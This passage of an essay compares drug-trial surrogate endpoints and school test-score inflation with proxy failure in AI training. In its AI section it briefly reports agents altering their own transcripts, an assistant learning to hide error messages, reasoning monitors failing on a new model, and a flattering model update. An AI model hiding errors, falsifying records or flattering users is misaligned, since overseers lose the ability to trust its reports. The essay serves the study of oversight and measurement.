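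National death statistics didn't reveal the harm either. If all 200,000 users had faced the same added risk as the patients in CAST, the drugs would have killed about 9,000 of them in ten months. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, looked for extra deaths in national data after a popular book claimed that the drugs had killed people on the scale of a war. Coronary death rates in the United States fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no deviation as sales rose or when sales of this class of drug fell by 75% after CAST. They concluded that the data easily ruled out 6,000 or more extra deaths a year. Many users probably had a lower added risk than the patients in CAST. But these figures could still hide a few thousand extra deaths a year, so even complete records of true outcomes can fail to reveal harm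 without the right comparison.

### Raising "good" cholesterol

People with low HDL, or "good", cholesterol have more heart disease. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib blocks a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles in the blood. The ILLUMINATE trial gave 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, or "bad", cholesterol by 25%.

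An independent board reviewed deaths and other major events every month. On December 1, 2006, it found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it, according to Pink Sheet (2006). Pfizer ended development the next day. Days earlier, its chief executive had told investors that torcetrapib would be one of the most important drugs of its generation, according to *Drug designed to raise HDL levels falls down* (Honey, 2007). In the final analysis, the risk of death was 58% higher with torcetrapib, and the risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25% higher.

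Torcetrapib wasn't on sale, and Pfizer had intended to apply for a license in 2007, according to Mail & Guardian's *Pfizer withdraws heart drug* (2006). NEJM Clinician reports that the trial stopped after a median follow-up of 550 days instead of the planned average of 4.5 years. Because this check came before approval, rather than two to four years after it as in CAST, the people harmed were trial participants rather than the general public.

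A second surrogate, imaging of disease in the arteries, also failed to show that torcetrapib was lethal. In other trials that used imaging, the drug neither helped nor substantially worsened the disease, according to HCPLive's *The HDL-C Conundrum*. The images were better evidence than the HDL levels because they showed that the rise in HDL wasn't clearing arteries, but they suggested only that the drug was useless.

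The cause of the harm remains uncertain. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mm Hg, an obvious possible cause, but patients whose blood pressure rose most had a lower death rate than the rest, as the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports. Deaths from causes other than heart disease also increased. Barter, Rye and colleagues (2012), in *Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused by torcetrapib*, found harm only among patients on the lowest dose of atorvastatin. I put little weight on this finding because they looked for it after the trial, and because doctors had chosen the doses to reach a cholesterol target, so patients on different doses also differed in other ways.

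### Lowering blood sugar

Doctors monitor diabetes with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. In observational studies, each extra percentage point of HbA1c was associated with 18% more cardiovascular events and 12% to 14% more deaths. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c to normal would prevent these events and deaths. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports that 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease received treatment aimed at an HbA1c either below 6.0% or between 7.0% and 7.9%.

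The intensive group reached a median level of 6.4%, and the standard group 7.5%. The earlier studies suggested that the intensive group would have about an eighth fewer deaths. Instead, 257 of its patients (5.0%) died, compared with 203 (4.0%) in the standard group, or one extra death for every 95 patients treated for 3.5 years. A government-appointed monitoring committee recommended stopping the intensive treatment, and the trial switched those patients to the standard target 17 months early. Investigators outside the coordinating center and the institute's project office didn't know how many patients in each group were dying, so they couldn't adjust their treatment to the results.

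One of the hard outcomes was misleading. Nonfatal heart attacks were less common in the intensive group (3.6% versus 4.6%). The combined count of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was also slightly lower in that group, although chance could explain that difference. If the committee had monitored only nonfatal heart attacks, it would have considered the treatment a success.

Gerstein and colleagues couldn't explain the extra deaths. Dangerously low blood sugar was about three times as common with intensive treatment, and the 2026 review *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* reports that researchers considered this the cause. But the trial's reviewers had attributed only one death in each group to probable low blood sugar. Because the trial compared whole treatment strategies, the drugs, the speed at which HbA1c fell and the low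 level it reached all remain possible causes.

Another trial, ADVANCE, suggests that the HbA1c level alone wasn't responsible for the higher death rate in ACCORD. Among its 11,140 patients, those treated intensively also reached a median of 6.4%, but their death rate was 7% lower than the comparison group's, a difference that could be due to chance. A table in *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* shows that ADVANCE patients started at 7.2%, compared with 8.1% in ACCORD, and had severe low blood sugar much less often. The same surrogate value was therefore associated with different effects on mortality, depending on the patients and how their doctors had lowered it.

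ACCORD's blood glucose target was stricter than the recommendations of the time, as Home (2008) notes in *Safety of very tight blood glucose control in type 2 diabetes*, and doctors weren't widely using it. But guidelines already favored near-normal levels for some patients, and Britain paid family doctors partly according to how many of their patients had an HbA1c of 7% or less. In 2009, critics called the British target dangerous, and Griffin and Graffy (2009) defended it in *New QOF glycaemia targets are achievable and evidence based*. According to Diabetes on the Net, concern about the deaths in ACCORD led to a looser target of 7.5% in 2011, three years after the trial had stopped the intensive treatment. The correction may have taken so long partly because doctors' pay already depended on the surrogate.

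### Surrogates that worked

For some treatments, lower blood pressure has been a good predictor of longer life. In an early large trial in the United States, total mortality fell by 17% among people with mild high blood pressure who followed a stepped program that began with diuretics, drugs that make the body get rid of salt and water. A later trial in older people confirmed that low-dose diuretics improved survival and reduced heart attacks and strokes.

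Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a surrogate in trials of low-dose diuretics but not of new kinds of drug. In 1996, newer drugs made up nearly half of treatment for high blood pressure, and no completed trial had tested whether they prevented deaths or heart attacks in people without existing heart disease. Some evidence suggested that one class, calcium channel blockers, might cause heart attacks. Later trials largely removed this worry, and doctors now commonly prescribe calcium channel blockers as a first treatment. It took these further hard-outcome trials to show that the surrogate was more widely useful than Fleming and DeMets could have known.

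Cholesterol has a more mixed record as a surrogate. An analysis of 50 trials of older treatments, including diets and hormones, found that they lowered cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. Then a Scandinavian trial in 4,444 heart patients found that simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Many later trials of statins, the class of drugs that includes simvastatin and mainly lowers LDL cholesterol, also found fewer heart attacks and strokes. But LDL isn't a valid surrogate for every drug that lowers it, since torcetrapib also cut LDL by a quarter and more patients died.

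In HIV trials, the first popular surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Fleming and DeMets describe a review of 16 trials. The CD4 count improved significantly in seven of the eight trials where treatment delayed AIDS or death, and in six of the eight where treatment didn't. The likelihood ratio is (7 ÷ 8) ÷ (6 ÷ 8), or about 1.2, so a good CD4 result would raise a 50% chance that a treatment works to only 54%.

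Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, turned out to be a much better surrogate. Fleming and DeMets doubted it in 1996 because the new protease inhibitors reduced viral load substantially but only for a short time. Three-drug combinations that soon followed suppressed the virus for years. In randomized trials, these combinations reduced AIDS and deaths, and AIDS deaths fell steeply in countries that adopted them.

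These successes have some features in common. The virus and high blood pressure both lie on a main path by which the disease kills, the treatments changed them enough and for long enough to matter, and the treatments' other effects were small compared with the benefit. But doctors could have told a similar story about extra heartbeats before CAST. What they had for diuretics, statins and HIV combinations, and lacked for encainide and torcetrapib, was a set of trials that counted hard outcomes for similar treatments. A surrogate earns trust this way for one kind of treatment at a time, and a drug that works differently needs a new test. (None of these examples shows how often surrogates fail in general, because people write about the striking cases.)

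### How far the comparison with AI goes

A drug can't detect that it is being tested, change in response, or conceal harm. Torcetrapib had the same chemical structure before and after Pfizer measured HDL. The company chose which compound to develop, and investigators adjusted doses and treatments. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, these were mainly causal failures, with some ordinary selection error from choosing the most promising of several compounds.

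Drug trials therefore show that a proxy can fail badly without an adversary, and under much weaker optimization pressure than training applies to a language model. Pfizer's process merely failed to select against torcetrapib's hidden harm, whereas training can favor a hidden harm that raises the score. In the formal model by Lang and colleagues, for example, the assistant learns to hide error messages. I expect the proxy to do worse in that case.

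The success of these checks in drug trials is also weaker evidence that they would work for AI. Deaths are easy to count, and a pill can't interfere with the count, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident altered some of their own transcripts. Medical researchers can also recover from their mistakes. Across CAST, ILLUMINATE and ACCORD, about 120 more patients had died in the treatment groups than in the comparison groups by the time the monitors intervened or reported, but researchers could still stop the treatments and try others. The checks showed that the treatments were harmful but not why, which was enough to withdraw a drug but would be less useful to a developer trying to repair a model.

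The need to validate a surrogate again for each kind of treatment also applies to AI. A monitor that reads reasoning traces may work well on one model and poorly on a successor built differently, as OpenAI found with Astra. AI companies already use random assignment in A/B tests, but the A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update measured ratings and usage, which were surrogates for whether the new version was good for its users. A test closer to CAST would have compared the decisions people made after using each version.

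## How often and how late drug approvals are confirmed

Trials that count deaths can take years, and people with a fatal disease may not live that long. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA introduced accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition once a trial shows an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check that the benefit is real. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

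Patients therefore take the drug while researchers are still finding out whether it works. How well the later trial protects them depends on whether it finishes, how long it takes, whether it measures a hard outcome, and whether the FDA acts on the result. (Each approval covers one use of a drug, so a drug can lose one approval and stay on sale for another use.)

### Late and missing trials

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals through 2024. The FDA had converted 189 to full approval, and 45 had been withdrawn. The other 110 had no outcome yet, although 87 of those were less than five years old. In every disease category, the median time to full approval was under four years. The group supports the pathway and takes these figures as evidence that it mostly works.

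Many confirmatory trials still run late. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that in 2022 federal inspectors found 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 of which had trials past their original completion dates. One of the paper's examples is eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease in which patients make almost none of the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought the drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal to make a benefit likely. Dystrophin reached less than 1% in the trials, but the FDA approved the drug anyway in 2016. The company missed its deadline for confirmatory results and still sells the drug. In 2025 it published trials of two similar drugs, and neither significantly improved patients' ability to climb stairs.

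Cancer drugs account for most accelerated approvals, and researchers have followed them most closely. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

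It's less clear whether the process is getting faster. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the period, while the time to full approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. An analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite covers a longer period and finds that both times fell. Such averages can make recent years look faster than they are, because they include a drug approved two years ago only if it was withdrawn or fully approved within those two years.

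### Confirming a surrogate with a surrogate

A drug can receive full approval without proof that it helps patients, because the confirmatory trial often measures only a surrogate. Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim (2019), in *Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, reviewed 93 accelerated approvals. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival in 19 cases, improvement in the same surrogate used for the accelerated approval in another 19, and improvement in a different surrogate in 20 more.

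Later studies found somewhat higher rates of proven benefit. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) allowed almost four years or more for survival results to appear. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) counts confirmatory trials rather than approvals. The samples overlap, so the four results aren't independent.

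| Study | Sample | Longer survival shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim | 93 approvals, 1992–2017 | 19 (20%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 approvals, 2013–2017 | 20 (43%), including better quality of life |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 approvals, 2012–2020 | 27 (30%) |
| *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* | 102 confirmatory trials, 1992–2022 | 34 (33%) |

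Liu and colleagues also looked at the grounds for 48 conversions to full approval. The FDA based 19 on survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and 7 on tumor shrinkage. It granted the remaining conversion despite a failed trial.

A second trial on the same surrogate still has some value. Most of the original cancer trials had no comparison group, and a larger randomized trial can show whether the first result was a fluke. Suppose 100 drugs appear to shrink tumors in a first trial, but 20 of them do nothing and only appeared to work by luck. The other 80 do shrink tumors, but only half of them lengthen life. A perfect second trial of tumor shrinkage would remove the 20 flukes and raise the share of drugs that lengthen life from 40% to 50%. More trials of this kind would not raise it further, because the 40 remaining drugs that don't lengthen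 life do shrink tumors, but a trial that counted deaths could rule them out.

The confirmatory trial is then an absorbed check, because companies choose which drugs to develop partly by their effect on tumors and are rewarded for the same effect in the later trial. This is often planned from the start. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examines 38 drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017. For 23 of them, every required confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure.

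Defenders of the pathway reply that survival is too narrow a test. AJMC's *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* argues that clinical benefit can reasonably be defined in several ways. Patients may value extra months before their cancer grows, even if they don't live longer. A trial can also miss a real survival gain, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which makes survival in the two groups more alike. Some of the drugs without proven survival gains therefore probably do help, but a trial that measures only tumor growth can't show which ones.

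### One drug, two decisions

A drug can stay approved even after a required trial clearly fails. Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021), in *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials*, found 18 cancer approvals whose required trials had failed or never finished. By July 2021, companies had voluntarily withdrawn 11 of them and the FDA had revoked one. The other six remained in force, two of them as full approvals. The withdrawals came a median of 1.6 years after the bad news about the trial.

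The one the FDA revoked was bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer. It won accelerated approval in 2008 after a trial in which it roughly doubled the median time before the cancer grew, from about 6 months to more than 11. Neither that trial nor the later ones showed longer survival, and in the later ones the drug delayed growth by only about one to three months. (Kaltenboeck and colleagues write that the later trials found no benefit on either measure, but Gyawali and colleagues list progression-free survival as improved.) The drug also had serious side effects, and deaths from the treatment may have offset some of its benefit.

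In late 2010 the FDA announced that it would seek to withdraw the approval. The manufacturer, Genentech, appealed, and the FDA completed the withdrawal 11 months later. People whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed often described this as the pathway working as intended. The withdrawal came less than four years after the approval, and the FDA relied on the hard outcome even though the surrogate had improved.

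The FDA made the opposite decision about bevacizumab for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The drug again delayed tumor growth without improving quality of life or survival, the trial's main measure, but the FDA gave it full approval because of the delay. The decisions may have differed because glioblastoma patients had few other treatments, but they show that a failed trial doesn't determine a regulator's decision.

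Doctors may also keep using a drug after the FDA withdraws an approval. Gyawali and colleagues report that in May 2021, almost ten years after bevacizumab lost its breast cancer approval, the most widely used American cancer guidelines still recommended it for that disease. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, uses these guidelines when deciding which treatments to pay for.

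### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously had a preterm birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women. About 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA treated birth before 37 weeks as a surrogate for death and serious illness in newborns, though preterm birth also matters in itself.

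Makena's confirmatory trial had 1,708 participants and reported its results in March 2019, eight years after the approval. Birth before 35 weeks was almost as common with Makena (11.0%) as with placebo (11.5%). Death or serious complications affected 5.6% of newborns in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group. The trial did not reproduce the drug's effect on early births, so the failure here did not come from using early births as a surrogate for newborns' health. A second trial using the same surrogate would have caught it.

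Approval had made the trial harder to run. American women who could get Makena from their doctors had little reason to risk a placebo, and about three-quarters of the participants lived in other countries. Most of them also had a lower risk of preterm birth than the women in the first trial. The manufacturer could therefore argue that the drug might still help American women at high risk.

The FDA proposed withdrawing its approval of Makena in October 2020 and did so in April 2023, after a 30-month dispute. By then, doctors had been able to prescribe the drug for more than 12 years, and for four of those years they had known that the larger trial had failed.

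### Voxelotor and a second surrogate

Sickle cell disease deforms red blood cells, which then break down early and block blood vessels. This causes anemia, strokes and attacks of severe pain. Voxelotor helps the cells keep their shape by making hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, hold on to it more tightly. In the drug's main trial, hemoglobin rose by more than 1 gram per deciliter in 51% of patients on the higher dose, compared with 7% on placebo. The trial found no clear reduction in pain attacks. The FDA granted voxelotor accelerated approval in November 2019.

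Some researchers had worried that if hemoglobin held oxygen more tightly, it might deliver less oxygen to the body. A higher hemoglobin level would not reveal this problem. The confirmatory trial's main outcome was the speed of blood flow in children's brains, which is also a surrogate, used for stroke risk, rather than a measure of strokes or oxygen supply.

The warning came from deaths, which trials record regardless of their main measure. In 2024 the European Medicines Agency reported that eight patients on voxelotor had died in this trial of 236 children, compared with two on placebo. If the drug had no effect on mortality, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine, so the count alone was weak evidence. But data from ordinary care also suggested that patients had more pain attacks after starting the drug. Pfizer withdrew voxelotor worldwide in September 2024, less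 than five years after its approval and without the kind of dispute that kept Makena on sale.

The dispute over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was about whether the surrogate should have counted at all. The drug cleared amyloid plaques, which are deposits of protein in the brain. Trials had already measured patients' mental decline, with conflicting results, and the FDA's advisers voted against full approval. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval based on the plaques instead, and three advisers resigned. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial without establishing whether the drug slows decline. After aducanumab's approval, another plaque-clearing drug, lecanemab, was shown to slow decline modestly. That makes amyloid a more plausible surrogate, but it doesn't show that aducanumab works.

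### The price of delay

For a harmful drug, a simple expression gives the cost of finding out late:

harm before correction = users per year × excess risk × years of delay

If 10,000 people start a drug each year, it adds 2 percentage points to each person's risk of death, and the FDA withdraws it after four years, it kills 800 people. Halving the delay saves 400 of them. (The expression assumes that the FDA can still correct the mistake, so it doesn't cover the irreversible catastrophe in the deadline argument.)

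A good drug produces a benefit of the same form:

benefit of early access = users per year × reduction in risk × years gained

Approving a good drug two years earlier saves 400 people, assuming the same number of users and a 2-point reduction in risk. A policy has to cover both kinds of drug because nobody knows at approval which kind a drug is.

The years gained by approving a good drug early are unlikely to equal the years a bad drug stays on sale. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, drugs that lengthened survival reached full approval in a median of 2.15 years, and the others took 3.70 years. Suppose these times apply, good and bad drugs have equally many users, and bad drugs do as much harm as good drugs do good. Early approval then prevents more deaths than it causes only if at least 63% of the drugs are good. If a typical bad drug does only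 a fifth as much harm, because most failures are useless rather than lethal, the threshold falls to 26%. But the 3.70 years is the time to full approval, and a bad drug that gets full approval on a surrogate stays on sale after that, with no obvious end.

Naci and colleagues estimated that about 179,000 Medicare patients received cancer drugs early through the pathway, and that together they gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022. That is an average of five months each, but three approvals, nivolumab for melanoma and two lung cancer treatments, produced 68% of the total. About 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that later lost their approval.

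Breast cancer patients lived an average of only about 19 days longer, although three of the six approvals for their disease were for drugs that lengthened survival. Those drugs reached full approval after an average of 16 months, so few patients needed the early access. The drugs without a survival benefit took 36 months to reach full approval or withdrawal, and most patients received those.

The case for early access is strongest for the few drugs that work extremely well. Accelerated approval brought early HIV drugs to patients, and later imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukemia. Merck credits it with making pembrolizumab available about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that cancer patients had gained a total of 263,000 years of life by 2022. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To,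 Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports better results in ordinary care for most of the drugs studied. Most of the researchers work for Genentech, which sells drugs approved this way, and they didn't assign patients to treatments at random.

These gains are a good argument for approving promising drugs early, but not for withdrawing failed ones slowly. Nivolumab's patients would have lived just as long if the FDA had removed failed drugs a year sooner. Requiring companies to start the confirmatory trial earlier is a harder trade-off, because it can delay the good drugs too.

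### The 2022 reform

In late 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), partly in response to the dispute over aducanumab. The law lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approvals.

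FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains how the agency intends to use the first power. A trial counts as underway if it has started enrolling patients, has a reasonable completion date and is making enough progress to meet it. If approval would make recruitment especially difficult, as it did for Makena, the FDA may require the company to finish enrolling patients before approval. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases.

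Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, was an early test of the new withdrawal procedure. Its manufacturer appealed, and the withdrawal took seven months, compared with 11 for bevacizumab and 30 for Makena. That is encouraging, but it is a single case. The reform also deals mainly with deadlines and enforcement, and it still lets the FDA accept a second surrogate as confirmation.

The FDA has shown some interest in changing that. In October 2025 the head of its drug center announced a review comparing past surrogates with what later happened to patients, according to BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025). In a 2026 draft policy, the agency prefers hard outcomes to surrogates "when feasible", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The FDA's main guidance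 on the reformed pathway was also still a draft in May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

In February 2026 the FDA made one clinical trial, rather than two, its default requirement for approvals in general, which makes later evidence more important. Its leaders said this would cut costs and bring drugs to patients sooner, and that even several trials can lead to a wrong conclusion. Aaron Kesselheim, a coauthor of several of the cancer studies, said in KFF Health News's *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the change would put a lot of pressure on checks after approval. The outlet found that hundreds of required studies of drugs and medical devices were already behind schedule.

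In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew an application for a lung cancer drug after the FDA found their data insufficient for accelerated approval, as Choudhury reports in *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy*. On September 30, the FDA withdrew the accelerated approval it had given another lung cancer drug, Zepzelca, more than six years earlier for patients whose cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. A confirmatory trial had failed to show longer survival, according to Attobrah (2026) in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*.

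In August, however, a senior official had granted accelerated approval to Tudriqev, a melanoma treatment, against the recommendation of the FDA's review team. BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again* reports that outside advisers had voted 10 to 3 in favor of the drug. The confirmatory trial was already enrolling patients, as the reform intends, but the company doesn't expect the main results until September 2030.

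## Second measurements in schools, policing and pollution control

Public services rarely have an outcome as clear as survival, but they often have two measures of the same activity, with rewards or penalties attached to only one. If that measure improves and the other doesn't, the improvement may not be real.

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed what is now called Campbell's law: the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure people are under to corrupt the number, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. One of his examples was American police departments that were judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers inflated the figure by not recording complaints, or by recording them only once they had solved the crime. Judging departments this way also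 corrupted justice, because burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they probably hadn't committed.

Campbell thought tests could be useful indicators of what students know under normal teaching, but not once the scores became the goal. An outside evaluator discovered that contractors in Texarkana, whose pay depended on students' test gains, had taught the students the answers to questions on the final test.

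### State tests and the national assessment

In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded and penalized schools according to changes in their scores on a state test called KIRIS. Some Kentucky students also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that reports no results for individual students or schools. Fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP, as the testing researcher Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008). He said the scores should have moved more or less together because the tests were meant to measure similar skills.

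In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether the state's gains reflected real learning. Reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, which is a very large gain for a whole state. In mathematics, scores improved on both tests, but the gains on KIRIS were about four times as large. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky's teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

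Texas had a similar program, and its rising scores became known as the "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected how the state judged teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared TAAS with NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color, about as much as in the rest of the country. For comparison, an experiment with small classes in Tennessee raised reading scores by about 0.25.

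The two tests also gave different results for the score gap between black and white students. On TAAS, the gap shrank substantially, and by 1998 it was about half the size of the gap on NAEP, which was large and growing slightly. A state that relied on TAAS would have thought it was reducing the inequality.

Some of the improvement in Texas also showed up on NAEP. Fourth-grade math scores on that test rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the country as a whole. The gains on TAAS were larger still, so they probably combined real learning with score inflation.

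Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the students had taken TAAS. The table gives the correlation between pairs of tests, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

| Pair of tests | Comparing students | Comparing school averages |
|---|---|---|
| Outside science test and outside math test | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS math and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
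| TAAS math and outside math test | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Students who did well on TAAS math tended to do well on the outside math test, but the schools with the best TAAS averages did no better on it than the others. Uneven test preparation could explain this. The standard deviation of TAAS math scores was 13.6 points for individual students but only 3.8 for school averages. If preparation adds between 0 and 10 points to every score in a school, depending on the school, it hardly affects the ranking of students across all 20 schools but can substantially change the ranking of the schools. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from this part of the study because the schools came from one part of Texas and weren't a representative sample.

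### The reply that the tests cover different content

Defenders of state tests point out that NAEP follows a national framework, while a state test follows the state's own curriculum. If Texas teachers follow the Texas curriculum, scores should rise faster on the Texas test even if nobody is gaming it. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, accepts that differences like this can make trends diverge and that most studies can't separate the causes. He argues that a large enough divergence still makes score inflation likely when both tests are supposed to support similar conclusions.

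He distinguishes two ways in which teaching can inflate scores. Reallocation means moving time towards material that the test emphasizes. Suppose a subject has ten equally important topics and the test covers four of them. Teachers concentrate on those four, where students improve by 20 points, while their knowledge of the other six falls by 5 points. The test reports a gain of 20 points, but the gain across the whole subject is only

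(4 × 20 − 6 × 5) ÷ 10 = 5 points

The students have learned the four topics, so each answer on the test accurately reflects what they know about its topic. The error comes from treating those topics as a fair sample of the subject.

Coaching means teaching incidental features of the test, such as its format. Koretz's example is a test-preparation book that told students to memorize common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. A student who does this can answer the usual questions without understanding the theorem.

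In the ten-topic example, a test on all ten topics would reveal the problem, but a second test on the same four would also show a gain of 20 points. The second test is useful because its content is different, but a state can therefore argue that it measures the wrong thing. Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching the state test more closely to the curriculum doesn't remove the problem, because teachers can still neglect whatever the test leaves out. KIRIS was based on the state's own standards, yet Koretz told Education Week (2008) that it produced some of the most serious inflation in the research literature.

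Kentucky and Texas are also extreme cases. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), a study of state tests from 2009 to 2024, finds that state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. An earlier study of 26 states found a difference of 0.08 between 2003 and 2005. These differences could come from score inflation, test content or both.

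NAEP is also a noisy check on a single state. It typically tests about 1,750 students per state in each subject and grade, and roughly half of the variation between states' two-year NAEP trends is error. State tests cover nearly every student, so their trends are more precise but biased upward. Reardon and colleagues show that a state test trend, corrected for its average bias and its imperfect match with NAEP, can sometimes estimate the true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP trend does. An inflated measure can therefore still be informative if there is an uninflated one to calibrate it against.

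### Chicago's two tests

Researchers could make a closer comparison in Chicago, because students there had taken two multiple-choice tests for years before the city attached penalties to one of them. From 1996–97, students in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills (ITBS) to move up a grade. Schools where fewer than 15% of students reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. The city did not use the other test, the state's IGAP, in these decisions.

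By 2000, ITBS scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the level predicted from earlier trends in math and 0.2 above it in reading. Scores in comparable Midwestern cities stayed roughly flat. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found no comparable jump on the IGAP. (The journal version of the paper appeared in 2005.)

He then looked at individual ITBS questions. On the math test, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic skills, such as arithmetic, but by only 1.7 points for more complex skills, such as estimation and word problems. The ITBS gives arithmetic more weight than the IGAP does. In reading, students improved about equally on every type of question but most on questions near the end of the test, which suggests that they were trying harder or for longer.

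Schools also changed in ways that reading and math scores couldn't show. They placed more students in special education, which exempted many of them from the test, and held more students back, even in grades where the new rule didn't apply. Science and social studies scores rose more slowly than reading and math scores. These changes fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which people neglect unrewarded work.

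In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob was more cautious about comparing the two tests. They had followed different trends even before the new policy, so they probably measured somewhat different skills. Students may also have put less effort into the IGAP once it no longer seemed to matter. He objected to dismissing gains that appear on only one test, since a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something useful.

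Another complication is that the IGAP was the more important test before 1996. Newspapers published each school's results, and in 1995 the state began using them to put weak schools on a watch list. If schools had been preparing students for the IGAP and then started preparing them for the ITBS instead, the loss of IGAP preparation could have hidden some real learning after 1996. A test that has no stakes now is a less reliable check if it had stakes when the comparison began.

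### Altered answer sheets

Some teachers didn't bother to teach the test and changed their students' answers instead. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt looked for this in Chicago's records using two signs:

- Scores in a class rise unusually fast in one year and then rise very little, or fall, the next. Real knowledge mostly stays with students when they move to a new teacher, but altered answers don't.
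- The answer sheets have improbable patterns. Many students in the class give identical answers to a run of consecutive questions, for instance, or miss easy questions and get hard ones right.

Either sign can have an innocent explanation. An excellent teacher can produce a large gain, and students who learned the same mistake will give the same wrong answer. But there is little reason for the two signs to occur together in honest classes, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how common cheating was from how often classes were extreme on both. They concluded that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classes each year.

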